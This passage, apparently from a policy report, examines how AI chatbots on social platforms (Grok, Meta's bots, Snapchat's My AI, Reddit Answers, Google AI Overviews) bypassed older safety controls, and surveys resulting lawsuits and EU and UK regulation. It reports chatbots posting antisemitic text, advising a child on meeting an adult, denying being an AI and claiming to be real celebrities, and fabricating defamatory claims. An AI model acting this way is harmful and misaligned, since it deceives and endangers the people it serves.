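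In June an investigation found that Grok's platform still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women outside X's public threads, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). On its *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* page, xAI now promises to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the person pictured, or someone acting for them, has to find the image first.

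### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Six months before the image episode, Grok posted text of a kind covered by X's hate rules. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Late on 7 July, xAI also updated software that supplies Grok with material. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

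X's hateful conduct policy, dated April 2023, bans spreading fearful stereotypes about a religious or ethnic group and targeting people with degrading tropes. Unlike the bikini edits, Grok's antisemitic and extremist posts were text of a kind that X's classifiers and moderators had handled for years. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok's X account was frozen that evening, although people could still use the chatbot privately.

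xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" late on 11 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, and that it had removed the code and restructured the system.

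Musk gave a different explanation the next day. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. He may have meant Grok's general tendencies rather than this particular failure. An outsider can't tell from these statements how much the new instruction, the old code and the model's training each contributed.

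xAI's account also suggests a weakness in how X handles hateful posts. X often makes such a post harder to find instead of deleting it, for example by leaving it out of search results and timelines. If Grok could still retrieve these posts, it could repeat their ideas in a prominent reply. It isn't known whether X excluded them from the material Grok read.

### Lost controls, new capability and product choices

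The sexualised images of children are the clearest case of a lost protection. X's rule already covered AI-generated media, but its main detection method couldn't recognise new pictures. CCDH's figure amounts to one such image in every 200 Grok images. X publishes no comparable rate for ordinary uploads, so a strict before-and-after comparison is impossible, but the rate for uploads is very probably far lower. X's controls also failed with the July 2025 posts, because the hate rule had not changed and plainly applied.

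X's rule covered at least some nude images of adults, but the 2024 audit suggests that X was already enforcing it badly before Grok could edit photographs. Grok made the poor enforcement much easier to exploit.

The bikini edits came mostly from a new capability. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed elsewhere, but X had no clear rule against asking its own software for a revealing edit. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) bans users from creating or manipulating such images and from prompting for them, even if the prompt fails. Anyone can now report a violation. But X used to promise to suspend the original poster immediately, and now says only that it "may" do so. The policy sets rules for users but does not commit X to making Grok refuse particular requests.

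The companies chose to offer a mode for adult content, put an edit button on other people's photographs, publish the results in public threads and leave the Grok app more permissive than X. Some nudity was intentional, since Musk said the adult setting should allow it, but only for imaginary adults.

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualized images (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to Grok. If that is true, some of the apparent control failures were deliberate. The AI company, now called SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted.

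xAI had already taken that position to court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child abuse material, its first case of this kind (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

X could have prevented many of the images that Fontana and colleagues found by acting against the users responsible. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended each user after their first confirmed case, at least 687 images would not have appeared. But each user's first image would still have been public before X could act, so only a check before publication would have protected the people in those images.

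## Chat assistants on social platforms: age limits, impersonation rules and community rules

Many of a social network's protections depend on accounts and communities. Networks give teenagers' accounts tighter settings than adults', close accounts that impersonate others, and let volunteer moderators delete posts that break a community's rules. A built-in assistant has no age and belongs to no community, and the company that enforces the rules also runs the assistant. The assistant can therefore do things that would get a person suspended, as Grok can on X.

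### Meta's standards for chatbots

Meta bans children under 13 from Facebook and Instagram and prohibits some contact between adults and teenagers. To enforce the second rule, it has to know both people's ages. A child who talks to a Meta chatbot is the only person in the conversation, so the child's protection depends on the rules Meta writes for the chatbot.

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Dawn carried the story as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The standards applied to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and to other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training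 the products (Willison, 2025). One output that the standards classed as acceptable described a child's body as "a work of art", according to Jackson's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* (2025).

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that the company changed the standards after Reuters raised concerns. Meta also said the passage had been an error, which US Senator Edward Markey found hard to accept because the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the document. His *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

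If the reported approval is accurate, Meta's written policy allowed the behaviour, and even a filter that enforced the policy perfectly would have let a romantic message to a child through. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots sent such messages to children.

Meta rewrote the bad rule. But if contractors had already used the old version to judge training examples, the models may have kept some of the behaviour after the passage was removed. Only testing the chatbots could show whether the change worked.

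The day after the Reuters story, Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents so that Congress could investigate (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). According to the Illinois Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general also called on the major AI companies that year to prevent sexually inappropriate conversations with children.

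In January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would temporarily lose access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented or borrowed personalities. Newser's *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta* reports that the block would cover anyone who had given a teenage birthday, as well as self-declared adults whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age-prediction software. Including the second group addressed a basic weakness of age settings, since children can lie about their age when they sign up.

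Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, although the standards Reuters obtained covered both the assistant and the characters. According to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*, Meta said the assistant had youth protections and that it was rebuilding the characters with new parental controls. Court filings published around the same time alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had favoured looser restrictions and initially opposed parental controls. Meta disputed that account.

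### What the courts and states required of Meta

Those filings came from a lawsuit that New Mexico brought against Meta in 2023, well before the chatbot standards became public. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jury had to count people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The penalty therefore concerned Meta's platforms in general, and nobody can say how much of it, if any, relates to chatbots.

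In its later ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised conversations with its chatbots. The court relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots. Most of the surrounding findings concern older features such as recommendations, notifications and endless scrolling.

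The ruling also gives some idea of how well Meta protected children before it added chatbots. In an internal document from June 2019, Meta reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". In 2020 an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. These figures show that Meta's older products were already exposing teenagers to unsafe adults, but they can't serve as a baseline for chatbot conversations because they measure introductions between people.

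A New Mexico judge ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, along with other safety measures, and fined Meta $567 million. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the measures would apply only to children in New Mexico and had no deadline, and that Meta planned to appeal.

Three weeks later Meta settled a separate case with 52 attorneys general from other states, territories and the District of Columbia. It denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta has a year to introduce a system that distinguishes children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but the states will apparently have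 to keep the audit reports confidential.

The other main terms limit teenagers' time on the apps, overnight access and notifications. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists no restriction on chatbots. Better age detection could still help, since a chatbot can't apply a rule for teenagers without identifying which users are teenagers. But it also needs an adequate rule, and Meta's 2025 standards included one that failed to protect teenagers.

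New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said Meta's settlement didn't go as far as the order his state had already won (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had joined the settlement, said on the day of the announcement that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

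### My AI on Snapchat

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat, more than two years before the Meta story. The company began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February. All UK users had it by 19 April.

Snap often tries new features on subscribers first, and My AI's early users were unusually young. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK, according to figures Snap supplied in 2024, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users there during the seven weeks before general release. Both figures appear in the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which sets out the results of an inquiry into My AI by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

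Snap's age setting was connected to its chatbot, My AI. When a user sent a message, Snap passed it to OpenAI along with earlier messages, Snap's instructions and information such as whether the user's profile gave an age between 13 and 17. OpenAI's model wrote a reply, which Snap checked against a list of terms and replaced with an error message if it found one. Messages on certain subjects produced vetted information and self-help resources instead.

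Tests reported by The Washington Post suggest these measures weren't enough. A lawsuit that West Virginia filed against Snap on 5 November 2026 alleges that My AI told a user who claimed to be 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. It also alleges that My AI advised a user who said she was 12 on making a first sexual encounter "romantic" with a 31-year-old man she was planning to meet. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) notes that the state's claims remain unproven.

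One possible cause is that Snap took the age from the user's profile, while the testers gave theirs in the conversation. If a tester used an account with an adult birthday, the model would have received conflicting ages. A list of forbidden terms could also miss a reply that contained no alarming words but was dangerous for a child of that age. The examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but My AI should have refused in both conversations whatever birthday was on the account.

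The lawsuit also concerns Ghost Mode, a Snapchat setting that hides a user's location from friends. West Virginia alleges that My AI can access a child's location even when Ghost Mode is on. Snap told the ICO that My AI receives only the user's city or region, and only if the user has let Snapchat access the device's location. Both accounts could be true. Ghost Mode may work as Snap designed it, but a child who turns it on could reasonably assume it also hides their location from My AI. Snap could extend the setting to My AI or warn users that it doesn't cover the chatbot.

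The ICO examined how Snap had assessed the risks to users' personal data, not whether My AI gave children safe advice. In October 2023 it provisionally found the assessment inadequate and proposed that Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had produced a better one. In the first four versions, Snap had recorded that a high risk to teenagers remained, which would normally have required it to consult the ICO before launch. Snap said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded this conclusion by mistake, and the ICO accepted the statement.

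Snap submitted a fifth version of its risk assessment in November 2023, almost nine months after My AI became available to teenagers. This version analysed the risks to 13- to 17-year-olds in much more detail. The ICO decided in May 2024 that it met the legal requirements and took no enforcement action, but its closing statement still called the case a "warning shot for industry" (ICO (2024)).

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission said it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice, alleging risks and harm to young users. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate and lacked concrete evidence. The department decides whether to bring a case, so the referral doesn't establish that Snap broke the law.

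### Celebrity chatbots on Meta's apps

According to West Virginia's complaint, My AI denied being an AI in some tests, claimed to be a real 25-year-old man, and then proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old. Chatbots on Meta's apps claimed to be specific people.

Social networks usually close accounts that impersonate people, often after the real person or a fan reports them. They allow parody if the account makes clear that it is a joke. Meta applied a similar distinction to chatbots. Engadget's *Meta reportedly allowed unauthorized celebrity AI chatbots on its services* reports that Meta told Reuters it prohibited "direct impersonation" of celebrities but accepted celebrity characters labelled as parodies.

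In late August 2025, Reuters reported finding dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that borrowed the identities of stars such as Selena Gomez and Taylor Swift without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Swift "parody" bots (Taipei Times, 2025). Engadget identified the employee as a product lead in Meta's generative AI division.

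The chatbots often insisted that they were the real celebrities. One of the Swift bots flirted with a Reuters tester and invited him to the singer's home in Nashville. A parody label is less reliable on a chatbot than on an ordinary account, where a person writes the posts and can keep the joke obvious. The chatbot generates a new reply each time and can contradict its own label. A reviewer who checked only the bot's name, picture and description might approve it without seeing it claim to be real.

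Meta also let users create public chatbots of child celebrities. When a tester asked one based on Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image and added, "Pretty cute, huh?" A parody label would not protect Scobell from such an image.

The employee's three bots recorded more than 10 million interactions before Meta removed them, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. That suggests many people used the bots, although one person can account for many interactions and most may have been harmless. Meta deleted about a dozen celebrity bots shortly before Reuters published its story. It acknowledged that such content broke its policies and blamed its failure to enforce them.

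That explanation fits the image of Scobell and the bots that claimed to be real, since Meta said its rules already prohibited direct impersonation. It doesn't fully explain the flirtatious parodies, because Meta had chosen to allow celebrity characters without the celebrities' consent. If Swift objected to a correctly labelled bot of her, Meta would have to change its rules to require permission before better enforcement could remove it.

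Deleting a dozen bots also leaves in place the tool used to make them. Meta could check names and pictures when a user creates a chatbot, but it would still have to test the conversations, because a bot with an invented name could claim to be Taylor Swift during a chat.

### Reddit Answers and the limits of moderators' powers

Reddit leaves much of its moderation to volunteers. Each of its thousands of communities has its own subject and rules, and its moderators can remove posts and comments that break those rules. A community for doctors can therefore be much stricter about medical claims than one where patients swap personal stories.

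Reddit Answers is an AI feature that responds to questions using posts from across the site. In October 2025 a moderator of r/familymedicine, a community for family doctors, noticed that it was adding related material to users' posts and spreading what the moderator called "grossly dangerous misinformation". Moderators could not disable the feature, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'*.

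A healthcare worker tested the assistant by posting in the community. A link to information on treating chronic pain appeared below the post. The first source cited there urged people to stop taking their prescribed medicines and use high doses of kratom, a plant-based drug that some US states ban. The worker also asked about medical uses of heroin. One answer contained a warning, but another drew on a user's claim that heroin had saved their life.

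Reddit Answers displayed the advice in r/familymedicine, where nobody had posted it. Someone might describe their experience with kratom in a support group without breaking that group's rules. When Reddit Answers cites that story beneath a discussion among doctors, the story appears without its original context and takes on some of the medical community's authority. The r/familymedicine moderators can't delete the original, because it belongs to another community, and they had no way to remove the link from their own page.

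Reddit lacked a control here. It put AI answers in places where moderators were responsible for the content, but gave them no power over those answers. Nothing suggests that a written policy allowed the feature to recommend kratom or heroin. Moderators' powers also regressed, since they could have removed the same advice if a user had posted it as a comment. The evidence on harmful answers is more limited. It comes from one moderator's report and one person's tests, so it doesn't show how often the feature gave dangerous advice or whether anyone followed it.

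Reddit told 404 Media, the news site that reported the case, that it had updated the feature to stop showing related answers on sensitive topics on the pages of individual posts. That would remove the kratom link from the doctors' discussion if Reddit's software recognised chronic pain as a sensitive topic. But Reddit still decides what counts as sensitive, and this varies between communities. A question about stopping a medicine may need no special treatment in a group for pharmacists but could be dangerous in one for people with bipolar disorder. If moderators could turn the feature off, each community could decide for itself.

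## Legal responsibility for generated output and duties before launch

If a Reddit user tells people in pain to replace their medicine with kratom, the law in many countries holds that user responsible and largely shields Reddit. Reddit Answers complicates this, because Reddit's own software restates the advice. Courts have started to decide who is responsible for generated text like this, mostly in cases against Google. Regulators in the EU, the UK and Australia also expect companies to examine what harm a new feature could do, in some cases before launch.

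### Who answers for an ordinary search result

EU law shields a company that stores other people's material as long as it doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to search engines in 2018. It held that nobody can reasonably expect a search engine to check every page before linking to it, and that a general duty to check would threaten a service the internet depends on. A search engine therefore has to act only after someone alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. German lawyers call a company in this position an indirect interferer, as opposed to a direct interferer, which causes the harm itself and has to act without waiting for a complaint.

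American law is more favorable to websites. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects them from defamation claims over other people's words, even if they received a complaint and did nothing.

All of these rules assume that somebody else wrote the words, so the injured person can at least try to sue the author. When a model combines accurate information from two pages into a false sentence, there may be no other author to sue.

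### The Munich publishers

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and ignored letters among the shop's methods, and advised readers not to pay. A search six days later produced a similar answer, with an added claim about unexpected bills after phone calls.

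The publisher and a related company sued Google. In its judgment of 28 May (case 26 O 869/26), the regional court LG München I (2026) found that the AI had associated them with companies they had no connection to. The first source in the overview was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and it didn't mention the plaintiffs. None of the linked pages made the connection.

The publishers had complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

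Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically. It could therefore be liable only for an obvious violation, it said, and none was evident from the complaint. It submitted customer reviews and forum posts about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. It also argued that sensible users could see the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google saw no need for an urgent order because the text had disappeared.

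The court held Google liable as a direct interferer because the AI Overview used its own wording and structure and, above all, contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court also rejected the comparison with ordinary search. Google can't easily investigate a third party's website, but it can compare its own summary with the linked pages. An AI Overview also isn't essential in the way a search engine is, because people can manage the volume of online information with links alone.

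The fact that users could check the links didn't help Google either. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a front page that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court applied the same reasoning to the overview, which made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, because it had never accused them of anything. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a false statement that took some investigation to disprove could stay up with nobody responsible for it.

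The court observed that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared for this query. For the publishers, that makes the case a fairly clear regression from search results alone, though one query doesn't show how often such mix-ups happen.

### How far the ruling reaches

The order bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court refused to limit the order to German territory. But the order is interim, and the court based it partly on a sworn statement, without a full trial. The court also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. The judges thought a duty that begins with a complaint might be worth considering, but it would not have changed the outcome because the publishers had complained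 twice.

Google told reporters that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision was known by early December 2026.

Within days of the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI answers. A perfume company had sued because searches for imitations of its fragrances produced AI answers with brand names and links to cheaper alternatives. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court saw the answers as a "new search result format" and found that the search engine had no "decisive influence" over their content. The court thought an average user would recognise the answers as a collection of information from other sites.

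The outcomes can be reconciled, because the answer in the Berlin case repeated information from other websites, while the one in the Munich case contained a made-up connection. The Berlin case also concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the Munich court thought readers would take the overview as a finished statement by Google and the Berlin court thought they wouldn't. Neither ruling appears to rest on a survey of what readers believe.

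A Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle under competition law in September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication the same month, and a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair competition law in May 2026. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, but the Berlin decision, which his analysis doesn't discuss, makes that claim too strong. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of the disagreement, but a ruling on unfair competition wouldn't necessarily decide a claim about reputation.

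If higher courts agree with the Munich court, Google could withdraw AI Overviews in Germany and still have a search engine. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that a chatbot company has no such option, because the generated answer is the whole product. Google raised a similar concern at the Munich hearing, asserting that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence and the judges were not persuaded. The check they had in mind, comparing a summary with its sources, would probably have caught the false link, but it wouldn't catch an error copied from a bad page.

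### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines that term to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Section 230 therefore doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helps to create, and the dispute over AI answers is about whether generating a sentence counts as helping to create it.

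Google's best argument comes from an older case about ordinary search results. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found an extract with the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The words came from a different court case listed next to his on the same page. He sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Google, even though Google had left the result up after he complained. The court held that automated changes such as removing spaces and altering fonts didn't make Google a creator of the content.

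Like the Munich overview, O'Kroley's extract placed an innocent name beside someone else's wrongdoing, and it did much the same damage. A defender of immunity would argue that an AI summary is a more advanced extract, because it draws on other people's pages, responds to a user's question, and involves no employee who chose to accuse anybody. Without immunity, a company could be sued over every mistaken sentence and might refuse to answer questions about named people. That would also suppress accurate answers, such as one about a builder's genuine convictions.

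Opponents reply that Google copied the words in O'Kroley's extract, whereas a language model writes new ones. If a claim appears on no source page, it's hard to identify the "other" provider that the statute requires. The people who wrote the training data are weak candidates, since none of them made the claim. Krista Baughman argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 doesn't protect this technology. She has a stake in the answer because she represents a plaintiff in one of the main lawsuits. Still, the statute's wording "in whole or in part" favours her side when a model has invented the accusation.

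Liability is much less clear when the output faithfully summarizes someone else's false article. A court could treat the article's author as the source and the summary as a form of extract. AI Overviews often mix the two kinds of sentence in a single paragraph, so a judge might have to trace each claim separately.

The clearest recent ruling on Section 230 and generative AI concerned advertising. Victims of a share scam sued Meta over adverts on Facebook and Instagram, one of which appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting a private group for stock tips. On 24 March 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230, because Meta's AI tools, which improve advertisers' text, had allegedly contributed to the adverts. Tushnet thinks the ruling "should be raising flags in a lot of boardrooms" (*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats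 Section 230, court says*, 2026).

Section 230 did not protect Meta in *Bouck*, where the company had allegedly helped write the adverts. The court later dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law displaced the claims, according to Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, Section 230 did protect the company, because the plaintiffs focused on how its algorithms spread the scam adverts.

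### American defamation suits over AI answers

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over about two years. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, sued Google in March 2025. Customers had cancelled contracts late in 2024, and former customers said they had learned through Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales. In fact, no government had ever sued the company. The case closely resembles the Munich one, and the lost contracts give Wolf River unusually direct evidence of harm. It was still pending when Baughman wrote about it.

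The activist Robert Starbuck's suit against Google has gone further. It alleges that Google's AI tools generated false statements that he had committed sexual assault, had criminal convictions and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The complaint lists 22 statements made between August and October 2025, all after Google's legal department had received his letters.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged damages, hadn't shown that anyone else received the statements, and hadn't shown "actual malice". Public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Delaware judge, Adams, rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. Google didn't invoke Section 230 in this motion, and it accepted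 for the motion's purposes that AI output can be defamatory.

The decision doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. At this stage Delaware courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Some of Starbuck's evidence is odd, such as a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objects that his own case depends on the AI being unreliable. His evidence involving his children, his colleagues and two people who approached him about the claims is stronger.

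In an earlier case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company's warnings about errors, and the journalist's own doubts, meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Warnings might therefore protect a company better in Georgia than in Munich. But the journalist was using a chatbot and checking its output, while someone who searches for a solar company may never notice a warning.

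Another early suit, over Bing's AI-assisted results, went to private arbitration in 2024 because of Microsoft's terms of use. Settlements and arbitration leave few precedents, and none of these defamation cases has produced a known ruling on whether Section 230 covers an AI search answer.

### The duty to assess a feature before launch

A lawsuit compensates or protects one person after a mistake. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms and search engines with over 45 million EU users to look for risks in advance.

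Article 34 of the Act covers what it calls systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. A company must assess these risks at least once a year and before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them. The assessment must consider the design of the service and its "related systems", including algorithms, content moderation and how the company enforces its own terms. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request.

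Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. It might redesign a feature, test its algorithms, speed up moderation or add protections for children. Article 42 requires the company to send its assessment and a description of these measures to regulators, and to publish them within three months of receiving the independent audit that the Act also requires.

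On paper, these articles suit regressions well. Before adding an image editor to a social network, a company would have to ask whether its hash matching can recognise a new picture and whether its suspension rules apply to its own bot. But the Act doesn't define a "critical impact", and the company is the first to judge whether a feature would have one. The public may see the assessment only long after launch, with confidential parts removed, so an outsider who finds a broken control on the first day can't check whether the company foresaw it.

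X introduced Grok's adult mode and its public image editing months apart. When features launch gradually, a company might decide that no single update is critical because each adds only a little risk, even though the final product is very different from the one it last assessed. Under a sensible reading of Article 34, the combined effect should count, but no court is known to have confirmed this.

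### The Commission's requests about Bing

The Commission began using these powers on generative AI in March 2024, less than three months before the European Parliament election. It asked Bing, Google Search and six large social and video services how they were reducing risks such as invented answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

Microsoft's reply on Bing didn't satisfy the Commission. On 17 May, the Commission sent a legally binding demand for internal documents and data on Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer, and gave Microsoft until 27 May to respond. It suspected that Bing might have breached the Act. The Commission could fine Microsoft up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for incomplete or misleading answers, and add daily penalties for lateness.

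The demand showed that the Commission considered a search engine's duties to cover any chatbot inside it, but did not find that Microsoft had broken the law. The demand may also have contributed to Copilot's block on election questions.

### X's risk reports and the Grok investigation

On 26 January 2026, after Grok had generated large numbers of sexualised edits of people's photographs on X, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's use on the platform. It had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing. It also covers whether X prepared a special risk report and sent it to the Commission before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact. The same day, the Commission widened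 an investigation it had opened in December 2023 to include X's recommendation systems.

A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Grok investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle reported that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk.

Despite this striking omission, X may have an unpublished pre-launch assessment of Grok, which the Commission can demand. The published reports are still poor evidence of care. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" and rated the controls as managed. According to Vergnolle, X's treatment of child protection dealt mostly with checking ages and limiting minors' access. Those measures would not protect the children in Grok's pictures, many of whom may never have had an X account.

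A company could argue that a report on X needs to cover only X, because Grok has its own app and website and a different company built it. On that view, the duties of a very large platform shouldn't extend to every service its owner runs.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Musk's companies offer Grok in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. Her argument is persuasive for Grok's public replies, which are themselves posts on X. It is weaker for private use of the Grok website, although pictures made there can easily end up on X. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define which systems count as related, so that platforms can't choose to leave integrated services out of their assessments.

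She also asks whether Europe needed a new law. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week she wrote, while the case under the older law was still undecided. Under the ban, a regulator no longer has to show that a company underestimated a risk before objecting to such a tool.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems directly, so a search engine with a built-in model could fall under both the AI Act and the DSA. To avoid duplicate work, the AI Act's introductory text places models embedded in very large platforms or search engines under the DSA's risk rules. Under that text, regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

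This arrangement depends on the DSA assessment including the model. If a platform leaves its chatbot out, it shouldn't benefit from the presumption, but this isn't explicit in the text. The passage is also a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but isn't binding by itself.

The AI Act gives little help to someone who is the subject of a false AI Overview. It does not change the existing liability protections for online services. In the Munich case, LG München I found that Google was the provider of the AI under the Act, but that the Act only allowed the publishers to complain to a regulator. The publishers won under ordinary German civil law instead.

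### Significant changes in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act sets a lower threshold than the DSA for requiring a risk assessment. Before making "any significant change" to a service's design or operation, a provider must assess how the change would affect the risk of illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it must do the same for content harmful to them. The duty applies to services of all sizes, and fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

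Ofcom, the British regulator, suggests in its guidance that a change may be significant if it affects a large share of users, a vulnerable group such as children, or how well the provider's existing safety measures work. The last of these comes close to describing a regression, so a company should consider how a new chatbot affects its old filters even if the chatbot seems harmless.

A feature's launch date affected whether the rule caught it. Providers had to complete their first assessments of illegal content by March 2025. AI Overviews had reached British users in 2024, so they belonged in that first assessment. AI Mode arrived in July 2025, and Google then had to consider whether it was a significant change.

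Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, two weeks before the Commission did. Among other things, Ofcom asked whether X had updated its risk assessments before making significant changes.

The Act covers generated content unevenly because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and for services where users share material with each other. An automated account can count as a user only if the service's owner doesn't control it. X's owner controls Grok's account, so its pictures are easier to bring under the Act as content that users created with a tool. Early in 2026 Ofcom explained that a chatbot could fall outside the Act if users couldn't use it to share content with each other, search several websites or databases, or generate pornography. The same model might therefore need a new assessment inside a search engine but none as a separate app.

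### The search code that Australia sent back

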